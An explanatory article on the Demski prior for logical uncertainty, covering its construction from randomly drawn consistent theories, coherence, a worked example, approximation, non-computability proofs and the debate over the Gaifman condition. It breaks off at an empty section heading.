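# The Demski prior: assigning probabilities to logical sentences by building random theories

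## What problem was the Demski prior meant to solve?

The Demski prior gives every sentence of a formal logical language a probability. A random process builds a theory by drawing one sentence after another and rejecting any that contradicts those it has kept, and a sentence's probability is the chance that it turns up in the theory. Abram Demski defined the prior in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) and showed how to estimate it. The prior is "computably approximable", as Scott Garrabrant puts it in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. This means that an algorithm's successive estimates converge to the right value, but no algorithm can determine how far the current estimate is from that value. People sometimes call the prior computable, which is too strong.

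A prior is a set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence and then revises by Bayes' theorem. Most priors cover facts about the world, but Demski's covers statements of logic and mathematics. Mathematicians already assign informal probabilities to such statements. Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a very large number N that nobody has yet tested for divisors. By the prime number theorem, a reasonable guess at the probability that N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Standard probability theory does not allow a guess of this kind, because whether N is prime is already settled and involves no randomness.

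### Sentences, theories and proofs

First-order logic builds sentences from variables, function symbols such as "+", predicates, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". "For every x there is a y such that y = x + 1" is a first-order sentence of arithmetic. A theory is a set of such sentences. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a list of axioms about the whole numbers, addition and multiplication.

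A theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Adding "2 + 2 = 5" to Peano arithmetic would make it inconsistent, since the axioms already imply 2 + 2 = 4. A theory is complete if it proves or disproves every sentence in its language. Peano arithmetic is incomplete because, for example, it can neither prove nor disprove the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

A proof is a chain of steps that follow fixed rules of inference. Proving "2 + 2 = 4" from the Peano axioms takes a few lines. The rules of first-order logic derive everything that follows from a set of premises and nothing that doesn't, so a computer that tries every possible proof will eventually list every consequence of a theory. But no computer can decide, for every sentence it might receive, whether that sentence will ever appear on the list. For example, if a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers,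 the search will eventually confirm it. If the equation has no solution, the search may run forever, and no program can recognise all such cases. Checking consistency is similar, because a search for a contradiction will eventually find one if the theory is inconsistent but will run forever if it is consistent.

### Coherence and logical omniscience

Probabilities over sentences should respect the logical relations between the sentences. Demski sets four conditions: a refutable sentence gets probability 0, a provable one gets 1, P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B, and P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B). An assignment that meets these conditions is called coherent. Yuan uses a shorter list with the same effect: a trivially true sentence gets 1, equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B). When A is trivially true, the last equation becomes P(B) + P(not-B)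 = 1.

A coherent P(A) can also be described as the chance that A belongs to a complete and consistent theory drawn at random. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces this description to the logician Haim Gaifman's 1964 work. On this view, someone who is certain of the Peano axioms can still be unsure about sentences those axioms leave open, because different complete theories extend the axioms in different ways.

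However, that is the only uncertainty left. Yuan gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Peano arithmetic is strong enough to prove which digit it is, so a coherent assignment that starts from the axioms must give the true answer probability 1 and the other nine answers 0, even if no computer on Earth could finish the calculation. Most people would instead give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Logical Induction* using the rule about implication. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner has to be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum.

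This assumption, that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience. It rules out logical uncertainty, which Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, define as probabilistic uncertainty about the implications of beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program is known. An observer might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, in which case they have to look at the coin. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, the observer can work out the answer by thinking, with no new observation. Bayes' theorem describes how to learn from observations, but not how to learn by thinking alone.

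People can also hold beliefs that contradict each other. Demski takes from Gaifman the example of Marin Mersenne, a seventeenth-century scholar who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. It is not, but its factors became known only in 1903. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication and primality, this mistake implies that 0 = 1. No coherent assignment can give all those beliefs probability 1, because it would also have to give probability 1 to a contradiction. Mersenne still did mathematics well, and a theory of how finite reasoners should hold beliefs ought to be useful to someone like him.

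Assigning positive probabilities to falsehoods while leaving the rest of the reasoning unchanged leads to absurd conclusions. Bloom and Demski show this with a bet on whether the googolth (10^100th) digit of π is odd. The bettor gives "odd" and "even" a probability of 0.5 each. One of the two is false, and in classical logic a falsehood implies anything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. The bet then appears to be worth at least 500 million. Some part of the logic therefore has to be weakened too, and it is difficult to say which.

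Attempts to assign probabilities to unproved logical sentences are much older than Demski's paper. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem at least as far back as the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. Gaifman, in the paper that Demski draws on, defined probabilities over a finite set of sentences and required consistency only along chains of deduction that stay inside the set. Garrabrant and colleagues object that approaches like Hacking's leave open the main question of what the probability should be before there is a proof.

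A prior over sentences is one answer. It can be coherent, and so logically omniscient, as long as it is an ideal that a limited reasoner approaches and never has to possess. In Soares and Fallenstein's description, the reasoner begins with a rough approximation, treats as possible any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, and discards an assignment when it finds a contradiction. Logical uncertainty then comes from the gap between the current approximation and the ideal. Demski made a similar suggestion in 2012: if the proof of a statement is too long to find in the time allowed, the approximation treats the statement as it would an unprovable one, by how well it fits the evidence. Demski adds that this is not a complete solution. Approximability matters so much here because an ideal that no algorithm can approach would be of little use to a limited reasoner.

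### Why Solomonoff's prior does not carry over

For predicting sequences of bits, an ideal of this sort already existed. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend it as a formal account of inductive reasoning in general. Take a universal computer, one that can imitate any other when it receives the right instructions, and feed it random bits as its program. The probability M(x) is the chance that the output begins with the sequence x. Since each bit of the program is a coin flip, a program of 20 bits comes up about once in a million tries and one of 40 bits about once in a trillion, so sequences with short programs get more weight. (Strictly, M is a "semimeasure", because some programs stop printing and their share of the probability goes missing.)

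M is attractive because of a property that Demski calls multiplicative dominance. For any computable probability distribution P over sequences, there is a constant α > 0 such that M(x) > αP(x) for every x. So whatever regularity P favors, M requires at most a fixed amount of extra evidence to predict as well as P. No program computes M exactly, but M is approximable, or "limit-computable", as Marcus Hutter put it in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a mailing-list thread that Laurent began in 2013.

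Demski gives two reasons why one way of using M for logic fails. The method is to number all the sentences, let the bit at position n record whether sentence n is true, and update M on the bits for whichever sentences one has accepted.

The simpler problem is that M has no information about what the bits stand for. Suppose sentence 12 is "2 + 2 = 4" and sentence 40 is its negation. Once bit 12 is known to be 1, coherence requires bit 40 to be 0. But some programs print a 1 in both places, and after any finite number of observations, some of those programs still carry weight. So M still gives positive probability to the negation of a sentence the reasoner has accepted.

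Demski's other reason comes from undecidability. The programs behind M print their bits in order on a one-way tape, but a search for proofs from a theory does not settle sentences in order. It might settle sentence 40 in a minute and sentence 12 in a year, and never settle sentence 7. A program that waits for sentence 7 before moving on will wait forever, and because provability is undecidable, it has no general way to tell which positions to guess at or skip.

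Demski responds to the ordering problem by letting programs print pairs, each consisting of a location and a bit, in any order. The pair (40, 1) sets bit 40 to 1. A program might print (40, 1) and later (40, 0). In the variant called M′2, such a program is thrown out and contributes nothing to the distribution. Demski compares this with a stricter variant, M′1, in which the first pair for a location stands, and a looser one, M′3, in which the latest pair counts. M′2 can reproduce M′1, because a program written for M′1 works under M′2 once it has a filter that blocks later changes to a bit. M′3 can reproduce M′2, because a program can imitate being thrown out by contradicting itself at every location forever. M′3 is the most powerful of the three, but no algorithm can approximate its distribution.

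M′2 is the natural comparison for a prior over theories, because a program that lists the consequences of inconsistent axioms will eventually contradict itself and lose its weight. But M′2 still isn't a prior over logic. If bits 12 and 40 represent a sentence and its negation, a program can set both to 1 and keep its weight, because M′2 only detects conflicting values at the same location. Demski concludes that the logic must be part of the random process itself, and that any prior that enforces both consistency and completeness will look like random sentences under a logical constraint.

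### From a mailing list to MIRI

The idea had begun three years earlier with a less definite construction. On 21 September 2009, in *prior over assertions*, a message to the One Logic mailing list, Demski asked what a preference for simplicity would look like for beliefs expressed in logic instead of as programs. He noted that Solomonoff's prior is affected by the halting problem, because a program may never produce a result and there is no general way to find out whether it will. The prior can still be approximated from below by adding probability to an outcome each time a program is found to produce it. A prior over logical theories has the same problem, but a theory that has already yielded results may also later yield a contradiction, and the probability it contributed must then be removed.

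Demski at first feared that such a prior would not converge, but the message explains why it does. For any one theory, the calculation adds probability at most once and withdraws it at most once. The N shortest theories therefore all reach their final states at some point, after which the only error comes from longer theories, whose total weight is limited and shrinks as N grows. The argument shows that this point exists but gives no way to recognise when it has been reached, which is the difference between approximable and computable.

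Two days later, another member of the list guessed that the result would be equivalent to Solomonoff's prior. Demski replied by comparing first-order logic to a machine that has no "halt" command but has a "self-destruct" command that withdraws everything it has printed. The machine's output is never certain to be final, but self-destruction is, and this preserves convergence. Demski had been discussing the alternative that May in the thread *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), which touches on a more powerful distribution of Jürgen Schmidhuber's that cannot be approximated to arbitrary precision.

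The 2009 message left open how to make the prior obey the laws of probability. The 2012 paper settled that by replacing ready-made theories with the sentence-by-sentence process. Demski wrote it at the Institute for Creative Technologies in Playa Vista, California, with funding from the US Army and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and published it in the proceedings of AGI 2012, a conference on artificial general intelligence. He hoped that priors over logic would help in studying realistic reasoning, noted that logical theories may be easier to examine than other representations of knowledge, and thought predictive accuracy might also improve somewhat.

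The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI, took up the prior at its workshops in 2013. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from the December workshop, Hahn (2013) judged it "closest to satisfactory" of the proposals then available. MIRI was interested because it thought that a machine that rewrites its own software must predict what a known program will do without being able to run through every case, so its reliability depends on how well it reasons under logical uncertainty. A year later, Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda for the institute still listed a satisfactory prior over logical sentences as an open problem.

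## How does the prior assign a probability, and can a computer calculate it?

The construction draws random sentences from a probabilistic grammar, which Demski calls G. G builds a sentence piece by piece, choosing each piece, such as an "and", a "not", a quantifier or an equation, with fixed probabilities. The language has infinitely many variables, predicates and function symbols, which differ only in their numbers, so G has to generate numbers too. It writes them one digit at a time. Each of the ten digits has a 1/11 chance of coming next, and so does stopping. So when G picks a variable, it picks number 7 with probability 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121, and number 42 with probability 1/1,331.

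Each element added to a sentence multiplies its probability by another factor below 1, so long sentences tend to be rarer than short ones. But every sentence S has a positive probability, written G(S). Each draw is independent of the earlier ones. Hahn uses a simpler rule that gives a sentence the weight 2^−length, so each extra unit of length halves its chance.

### Drawing a theory

The process starts with an empty list and repeats three steps forever:

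1. Draw a sentence from G.
2. Check whether it contradicts the sentences already on the list, taken together.
3. If it does, throw it away. Otherwise, add it to the list.

The check has to cover the whole list at once. For example, "A and B are not both true" is compatible with A alone and with B alone, but not with a list that contains both.

The Demski prior of S, written P_L(S), is the probability that S appears on the list at some point. Demski's 2012 paper starts from an empty list, but the list can instead start with a base theory, a set of axioms taken for granted.

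### Why the probabilities are coherent

Demski takes the four conditions for coherence, and their labels, from the philosopher Brian Weatherson's *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003). P0 covers refutable sentences, P1 covers provable ones and P2 covers implication. P3 requires the probability of A plus the probability of B to equal the probability of "A or B" plus the probability of "A and B".

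Weatherson wrote the rules to work with different logics. In classical logic, "A or not-A" is provable and "A and not-A" is refutable, so P3 gives P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. Intuitionistic logic does not accept "A or not-A" as a general law, so someone with no evidence either way can give both A and not-A a low probability. P_L uses classical logic, so the probabilities it gives to A and not-A always sum to 1.

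Demski proves in Theorem 1 that P_L obeys all four rules. The proof depends on the draws never ending. If a sentence S never conflicts with the list, the chance that S is still missing after n draws is (1 − G(S))^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If G(S) is one in a million, it is about 37% after a million draws and about 1 in 22,000 after ten million. So the process eventually draws and keeps S with probability 1.

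This applies to every consequence of the sentences on the list, because a consequence of a consistent list cannot contradict it. The finished list is therefore a complete theory, containing either S or ¬S ("not S") for every sentence S. If S conflicts with the list at some point, the list already implies ¬S, so ¬S will be added. If S never conflicts with the list, S itself will be added. The finished list is also consistent, since a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many sentences, and the process would have rejected the last of them to be drawn.

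The rules follow from this. A refutable sentence never gets onto the list, and a provable one always does, which gives P0 and P1. If A implies B, every finished theory that contains A also contains B, which gives P2. For P3, a finished theory contains "A or B" exactly when it contains at least one of them, since it would otherwise contain both ¬A and ¬B and contradict itself. It contains "A and B" exactly when it contains both. Each side of P3 then counts the theories with just one of the two sentences once and the theories with both twice. (The last equation of the printed proof has "A or B" where it should have "A and B".)

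P_L(S) is also at least G(S) for any S that does not contradict itself, because S might be the first sentence drawn.

### A small example

Suppose G can produce only six sentences, each with probability 1/6: A, ¬A, B, ¬B, A→B ("if A then B") and ¬(A→B). In classical logic, A→B is false only when A is true and B is false, so ¬(A→B) means the same as "A and not B". There are four possible finished theories. Each of the six possible first draws accounts for 8/48 of the total probability, and the table shows, in 48ths, how that probability is divided among the finished theories.

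| First draw | A and B true | only A true | only B true | neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| ¬B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A→B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| ¬(A→B) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 16 | 10 | 11 |

If the first draw is A, drawing A again changes nothing, and the process rejects ¬A. Of the other four sentences, B and A→B make B true, while ¬B and ¬(A→B) make it false, so the 8/48 splits evenly between B and ¬B.

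If the first draw is A→B, the next sentence that adds anything new is equally likely to be A, ¬A, B or ¬B. Drawing A makes B true as well, and drawing ¬B makes A false. Drawing ¬A leaves B equally likely to be true or false, and drawing B does the same for A. So "both" gets 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 of the row's probability, "only B" gets 1/8 + 1/8 = 2/8, and "neither" gets 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

Adding up the columns gives P(A) = 27/48, P(B) = 21/48 and P(A→B) = 32/48. These values satisfy P3, since P(A or B) + P(A and B) = 37/48 + 11/48 = 48/48, which equals P(A) + P(B).

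A has a higher probability than B because one of the six sentences, ¬(A→B), implies A and rules out B. Nothing in logic makes A more likely than B, and if G produced only A, ¬A, B and ¬B, each would have probability 1/2. So P_L depends on which ideas the language can express briefly.

### Conditioning and adding an axiom

Suppose a reasoner using this prior learns that A→B is true. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of B is P(B and A→B) / P(A→B). Since B implies A→B, the numerator is P(B), so the result is 21/48 divided by 32/48, or 21/32. The reasoner could instead restart the process with A→B as an axiom. The process would then continue exactly as it did after a first draw of A→B, giving B a probability of 5/8, or 20/32.

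The gap comes from the runs that rejected A→B, which make up 16/48 of the total. Conditioning discards them. Adding the axiom keeps their draws but changes what the process does with them. *The Two-Update Problem*, a post about this gap, compares the two cases by feeding the same sequence of draws to both versions of the process. Any sequence that led to a theory containing A→B leads to the same theory when A→B is an axiom, so those runs still give B 21/48. The others now turn out as follows:

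- Runs that began with A and then rejected A→B (4/48) now make B true, because A and the axiom together imply it.
- Runs that began with ¬B and then rejected A→B (4/48) still make B false.
- Runs that began with ¬(A→B) (8/48) now reject that sentence and carry on from the axiom alone, so B gets 5/8 of them, or 5/48.

That adds 9/48 to B, for a total of 30/48, which equals 20/32.

The same comparison proves that the prior is "monotonic", meaning that adding consequences of a sentence to the base theory never lowers the sentence's probability. Runs that had accepted the consequences are unchanged, and the sentence had been false in all other runs, so its probability can only rise. In the example, A→B is a consequence of B, and the probability of B rises from 21/48 to 30/48. The post contrasts this with the Worst Case Bayes prior, which chooses the probabilities with the best worst-case score.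 For two unrelated sentences A and B, taking "A or B" as an axiom can lower that prior's probability for "A and B" from about 1/4 to nearly 0, even though "A and B" implies the axiom. The author abandoned the Worst Case Bayes prior for this reason.

For a finite set of axioms, we can easily define the discrepancy away by starting from an empty list and conditioning on the axioms. Demski argues in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* that this misses the point, because any method of approximating the prior must account for proofs as it finds them, and that step does not look like a Bayesian update either.

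### Approximating the prior

No computer can run the process as defined, because the second step requires knowing whether a list of sentences is consistent. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* notes that this would take a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Demski's approximation replaces the perfect check with a search for contradictions that gets longer each time. To estimate P_L(A):

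1. Set the search time t to 1, and set two counters, y and n, to 1.
2. Empty the list.
3. Draw a sentence from G and add it to the list. Search for a contradiction for time t, and if one turns up, take the sentence off again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the list contains A or ¬A.
5. Add 1 to y if the list contains A, or to n if it contains ¬A. Then increase t by 1 and return to step 2.

The estimate at any time is y/(n + y). The search can use any proof method that would eventually find every contradiction. (The code printed in the paper tests the last sentence drawn instead of the list, so it would count a sentence that the search had just rejected. It also fails to clear that sentence before the next sample. The steps above follow the paper's explanation of the code.)

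Theorem 2 states that the estimate approaches P_L(A). The perfect process settles A after a finite number of draws, so it rejects only finitely many sentences before then, and each rejection has a finite proof. Once t is large enough for the approximate process to find all those proofs, it makes the same choices on the same draws. It never wrongly rejects a sentence, because a consistent list contains no contradiction. So as t grows, the chance that a sample differs from the perfect process falls towards zero. Early samples may be badly wrong, but later ones far outnumber them. After a million samples, the first thousand make up only 0.1% of the count.

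A sample can get stuck in this loop. Suppose that the list is inconsistent but the shortest proof takes longer than t to find, while adding either A or ¬A makes a contradiction easy to find. The search will then keep rejecting both, and step 4 may never end. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) fixes this in an algorithm for a later variant of the prior. Its check also rejects a list if it finds that some sentence and its negation are both incompatible with part of the list.

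*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes how to replace the random sampling with a calculation for the same variant. For a given t, the program works through the possible sequences of random choices until the remaining ones have a total probability below 2^−t, and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that produce A. At t = 10, the result is within about 0.001 of the probability that the time-limited sampler produces A. The calculation does not show how far the time-limited sampler's probabilities are from those of P_L.

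### Treating proofs as evidence

Finding a proof is not a Bayesian update, and Demski shows why this matters with a puzzle from Paul Christiano, another researcher on logical uncertainty. Two reasoners want to know whether every number has some property. Every number does have it, but their axioms cannot prove this. Both have a machine that checks one number at a time and gets slower as the numbers grow. The reasoner with more computing power has already proved the small cases and given them probability 1, so it learns nothing when the machine confirms them. It has to wait for large cases, while the weaker reasoner quickly gathers evidence from the small ones. More computing power might therefore be a disadvantage. The puzzle would disappear if proving a case raised the probability of the general claim as much as observing it does, but Demski warns that this is hard to arrange.

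*The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* considers starting with no knowledge of logic and conditioning on each proof. In the simplest version, every sentence independently starts with probability 1/2, and a proof that S implies R rules out the case where S is true and R is false. If no earlier proof has affected R, this halves the odds of S, for example from 1:1 to 1:2. S implies "S or R" for every R, so there is always another unaffected sentence that can halve the odds again. Similarly, "S and R" implies S, and proving this doubles the odds of S if "S and R" was unaffected. The probability of S can therefore settle only at 0 or 1, and if the axioms neither prove nor disprove S, the order of the proof search can determine which.

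Conditioning Solomonoff's prior over lists of truth values on logical consistency does not work either. The consistent lists have a total probability of zero, and Bayes' theorem does not define conditioning on an event with probability zero. Programs with access to a halting oracle could produce consistent lists with positive probability, but no algorithm can approximate a prior over such programs.

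### Why no program can calculate it exactly

An approximation only has to approach P_L(S) eventually, but a program that computed P_L would have to take a sentence and a margin of error, then stop with an answer inside that margin.

Suppose such a program existed for P_L with Peano arithmetic as the base theory. Provable sentences have probability 1 and refutable ones have probability 0. We could then build a second program, D, that runs the first with an error below 1/2 and outputs "yes" if the estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. D would always stop, and it would output "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one. Its output for the remaining sentences would not matter.

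But D cannot exist. The method of self-reference from Gödel's incompleteness theorem gives a sentence R of arithmetic that is equivalent to "D answers 'no' to R". Since D always stops, Peano arithmetic can prove what D answers. If D answers "no", R is provable, so D should have answered "yes". If D answers "yes", R is refutable, so D should have answered "no". Logicians call the provable and refutable sentences "computably inseparable". *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that this holds for every consistent theory with a computable set of axioms to which the Gödel–Rosser incompleteness theorem applies.

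Starting from an empty list does not avoid the problem. Robinson arithmetic is a weak theory of whole numbers with only seven axioms, which fit into a single sentence, Q. *There are no minimal effectively inseparable theories* (Cheng, 2022) lists Robinson arithmetic as a standard example of a theory with a stronger form of inseparability. Given any two non-overlapping lists that computers can generate, one including everything Q proves and the other everything Q refutes, a program can find a sentence on neither list.

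P_L(Q) is positive, since it is at least G(Q). P_L(S and Q) equals P_L(Q) if Q proves S, and 0 if Q refutes S. An algorithm that could always estimate P_L with an error below G(Q)/2 could therefore separate the sentences Q proves from those it refutes, which is impossible.

This obstacle applies to probability distributions in general. *Embedded Agency* (2019) states that no distribution a program can compute is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, so one has to give up either computability or consistency. A program can calculate the prior in simpler settings, such as the six-sentence example above. Hahn considers it feasible to compute, though slowly, for a reasoner that considers only a finite set of sentences. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can tell which of its sentences are provable. It is also complete,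 so if it were the base theory, every sentence in its language would have a probability of 0 or 1 that a program could calculate.

The same argument rules out a computable bound on the error. If a program could compute a stage after which the estimates of P_L(S) stay within 0.01 of the true value, one could run the approximation to that stage and get the answer. The estimates also do not give a reliable lower bound. If a program could approach P_L from below for every sentence, as programs can for Solomonoff's prior, it would also give upper bounds. The probabilities of S and ¬S add up to 1, so a lower bound for ¬S gives an upper bound for S. The two bounds would converge to the true value, and P_L would be computable, which it is not.

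The difficulty in computing P_L is checking consistency, because there is no computable limit on how long the search for a contradiction has to run. With a halting oracle to do the check, a program could compute P_L to any accuracy. Once both S and ¬S have been drawn, the process must have kept one of them, and it is easy to calculate how many draws make it 99.9% certain that both have come up. Eisenstat's later prior avoids the difficulty by using a consistency check that always finishes, and *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* identifies the resulting time limit as its key property.

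## What can the prior learn from evidence, and where does it fail?

Solomonoff's prior is valued for how much it can learn, and P_L can be tested in the same way if bit sequences are written as sentences. In Demski's encoding, the constant f1 stands for the whole sequence, the function f2 puts a 0 in front of a sequence, and f3 puts a 1 in front. The sentence f1 = f2(f2(f3(f3(f4)))) then means that the sequence begins with 0011 and continues with an unknown remainder f4. The probability of this sentence under P_L is the probability P_L gives to the sequence beginning with 0011.

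Demski conjectures that the resulting prior over sequences is exponentially equivalent to M′2, the variant of Solomonoff's prior whose programs print bits in any order and lose their weight if they contradict themselves. A prior P1 exponentially dominates P2 if there are constants α, β > 0 such that P1(x) > αP2(x)^β for every x. The two are exponentially equivalent if each exponentially dominates the other.

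β measures how much more evidence a reasoner might need with P_L than with M′2. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis, so if M′2 gives a hypothesis a probability of 2^−100, about 100 bits will bring it to even odds. With β = 3, P_L might give the same hypothesis a probability of only 2^−300, and the reasoner would need about 300 bits. Under multiplicative dominance, the reasoner would need only a fixed number of extra bits. So if the conjecture is true, a reasoner using P_L can learn whatever one using M′2 can, but may need several times as much evidence.

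Half of the argument for the conjecture is that first-order logic can describe any computation, so for any program, some theory implies exactly the bits it prints. The length of this description grows in proportion to the length of the program. If the description takes three times as many bits as the program, a weight of 2^−k becomes 2^−3k, which is where the exponent comes from.

For the other half, Demski describes a program for M′2 that reads its random input as an endless stream of sentences and prints every bit that follows from them. M′2 discards the run if the sentences are inconsistent. But an endless stream of random sentences contains a contradiction with probability 1, so M′2 would always discard the run. A program that reads a finite list avoids this problem, but someone would still have to show that it keeps enough weight, because P_L rejects only the offending sentence while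 M′2 discards the whole run. Demski calls the argument too informal to be a proof.

### Learning general laws

Let U be the sentence "every number has property S", and let E_n be "0, 1, 2, …, n all have S". U implies E_n, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(U | E_n) = P(U) / P(E_n).

Each new instance that was not already certain lowers P(E_n) and so raises P(U | E_n). If P(U) is 0.01 and P(E_n) falls from 0.5 to 0.02 as instances accumulate, P(U | E_n) rises from 2% to 50%. Under P_L, uncertain instances always raise the probability of a law U that does not contradict itself, because P_L(U) is at least G(U), which is positive for any such law.

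The probability of U approaches 1 only if P(E_n) falls to P(U). Let W be the sentence: "0 has S, and whenever x has S so does x + 1, but some x lacks S." W implies every instance of the law and also implies that the law is false. No contradiction follows from W in first-order logic, because first-order sentences cannot restrict x to the numbers reached by counting up from 0. The exception can be some further object.

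The process might therefore draw W first, so P(E_n) is always at least P(U) + G(W). If U has probability 0.01 and theories like W have a combined probability of 0.001, P(U | E_n) levels off at 0.01/0.011, or about 91%.

The Peano axioms rule out W for any property that the language of arithmetic can define, because they include the principle of induction. But a similar problem remains. Let S(x) be "x does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms", so that U expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic. A computer can check each instance, and the axioms prove them all. If Peano arithmetic is the base theory, each instance starts with probability 1, so observing it changes nothing. The axioms do not prove U, so its negation keeps a probability of at least G(¬U) forever.

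Demski concedes in the 2012 paper that the probability of a general law need not go to 1 as more of its instances turn out true. Demski notes that this fits the meaning of first-order sentences but seems undesirable in other cases. When a proof of the law is too long to find, Demski expects the approximation's estimate to rise as true instances accumulate, but cannot make this precise without further assumptions.

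### The Gaifman condition

To become certain of U in the limit, a prior has to satisfy

P(U) = lim P(E_n) as n → ∞.

The Gaifman condition requires this for every property S. Then, if P(U) is positive, P(U | E_n) approaches P(U)/P(U) = 1. The condition is natural when every object has a name. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) motivates it by noting that a language with infinitely many names still has only finite sentences, so a limit of longer and longer sentences is a sensible way to reach a claim about all the objects.

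In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) looked for priors that satisfy both the Gaifman condition and a principle they name after Cournot, that whatever is possible should have a positive probability. The principle's strong form covers every sentence that could be true under some interpretation, and they show that this form conflicts with the Gaifman condition. For example, W implies both E_n and ¬U for every n. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability of E_n ∧ ¬U shrinks to zero as n grows, so W must have probability 0 even though it could be true. P_L satisfies the strong form, since P_L(W) ≥ G(W), and therefore violates the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues keep the condition and weaken the principle, which gives them priors under which the probability of a general law can approach 1 as evidence accumulates.

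In July 2013, Demski argued in Laurent's mailing-list thread about this work that no approximable distribution satisfies the Gaifman condition. His argument starts from a coherent distribution that does satisfy it, conditioned on the simple facts of arithmetic, such as 2 + 3 = 5.

1. A true sentence of the form "there is an x such that…" follows from an example, so it has probability 1. A true sentence of the form "for every x…" has instances that all have probability 1, so the Gaifman condition gives it probability 1 too. The false sentences of both kinds have probability 0, because their negations are true.
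2. In a sentence with two quantifiers, such as "for every x there is a y such that…", each instance has only one quantifier. By step 1 the instances already have the right probabilities, and the same reasoning gives the right probability to the whole sentence.
3. Repeating the argument covers sentences with any number of quantifiers.

The distribution therefore gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. If an algorithm could approximate it, a sentence S would be true exactly when the algorithm's estimate for S eventually stayed above 1/2. The language of arithmetic can express that condition, because it is a claim about a program. But Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can define truth in arithmetic, so no algorithm can approximate the distribution. Demski concluded that the Gaifman condition seems useless for representing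 uncertainty about mathematics.

Hutter replied the next day that the prior was a model of induction and was never meant to represent uncertainty about true but unprovable statements. Someone who is unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 should treat the Peano axioms as general hypotheses and individual sums as data, and the probability will then converge to 1. Hutter described the prior as a "theoretical gold standard", an ideal to approximate, like Solomonoff's prior. He accepted that it is much further from computable than Solomonoff's, but argued that it is more powerful at induction. He also argued that any approximation should preserve the Gaifman condition at least for "hypotheses of practical interest".

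The first part of the reply largely concedes Demski's point, since Demski wanted a prior for logical uncertainty. The comparison with Solomonoff's prior is also weaker than it sounds, because Solomonoff's prior is approximable and Hutter's is not. Still, Hutter's remark about practical hypotheses suggests a compromise in which certainty in the limit is required for only some general laws.

### Requiring certainty only for the simplest laws

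A Π1 sentence has the form "for every x, R(x)", where a program can check R(x) for any given x. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 sentence. So is the sentence that expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a program can check R(x, y) for any given pair. The twin prime conjecture, that for every x there is a larger y such that y and y + 2 are both prime, is a Π2 sentence.

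At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Demski and Will Sawin of Princeton proved a theorem about any approximable distribution that meets some coherence conditions and converges to probability 1 on every true Π1 sentence. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, such a distribution must give "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" to some short, true Π2 sentences.

True Π2 sentences cannot all keep a reasonable probability. To see why, first consider a false Π2 sentence. There is some number n for which no y works, so "no y works for n" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. It contradicts the Π2 sentence, which by coherence must then have probability 0. Now suppose that every true Π2 sentence had a probability of at least 0.01. For any Π2 sentence, we could guess "true" whenever the current estimate of its probability is above 0.005 and "false" otherwise, and our guesses would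 eventually settle on the right answer.

No algorithm can do this for every Π2 sentence. The claim that a program stops on every input is a Π2 sentence, because it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. Let p be a program that runs the guessing procedure on the sentence "p stops on every input". On input n, p waits for a guess of "false" later than the nth guess, and then stops. If the guesses settle on "true", p runs forever on large inputs, so the sentence is false. If they settle on "false", p stops on every input, so the sentence is true. The guesses are wrong in both cases, and the same argument works with any other positive number in place of 0.01.

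P_L avoids this result because its probabilities do not go to 1 for every true Π1 sentence. With Peano arithmetic as the base theory, for example, the probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent never goes to 1. In return, every true sentence S keeps a probability of at least G(S), which is not close to zero when S is short. Leaving some true laws in doubt seems better than nearly ruling out a truth, because a reasoner can act on a law with a probability of 91% but needs an enormous amount of evidence to accept a truth whose probability is near zero.

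### Learning frequencies

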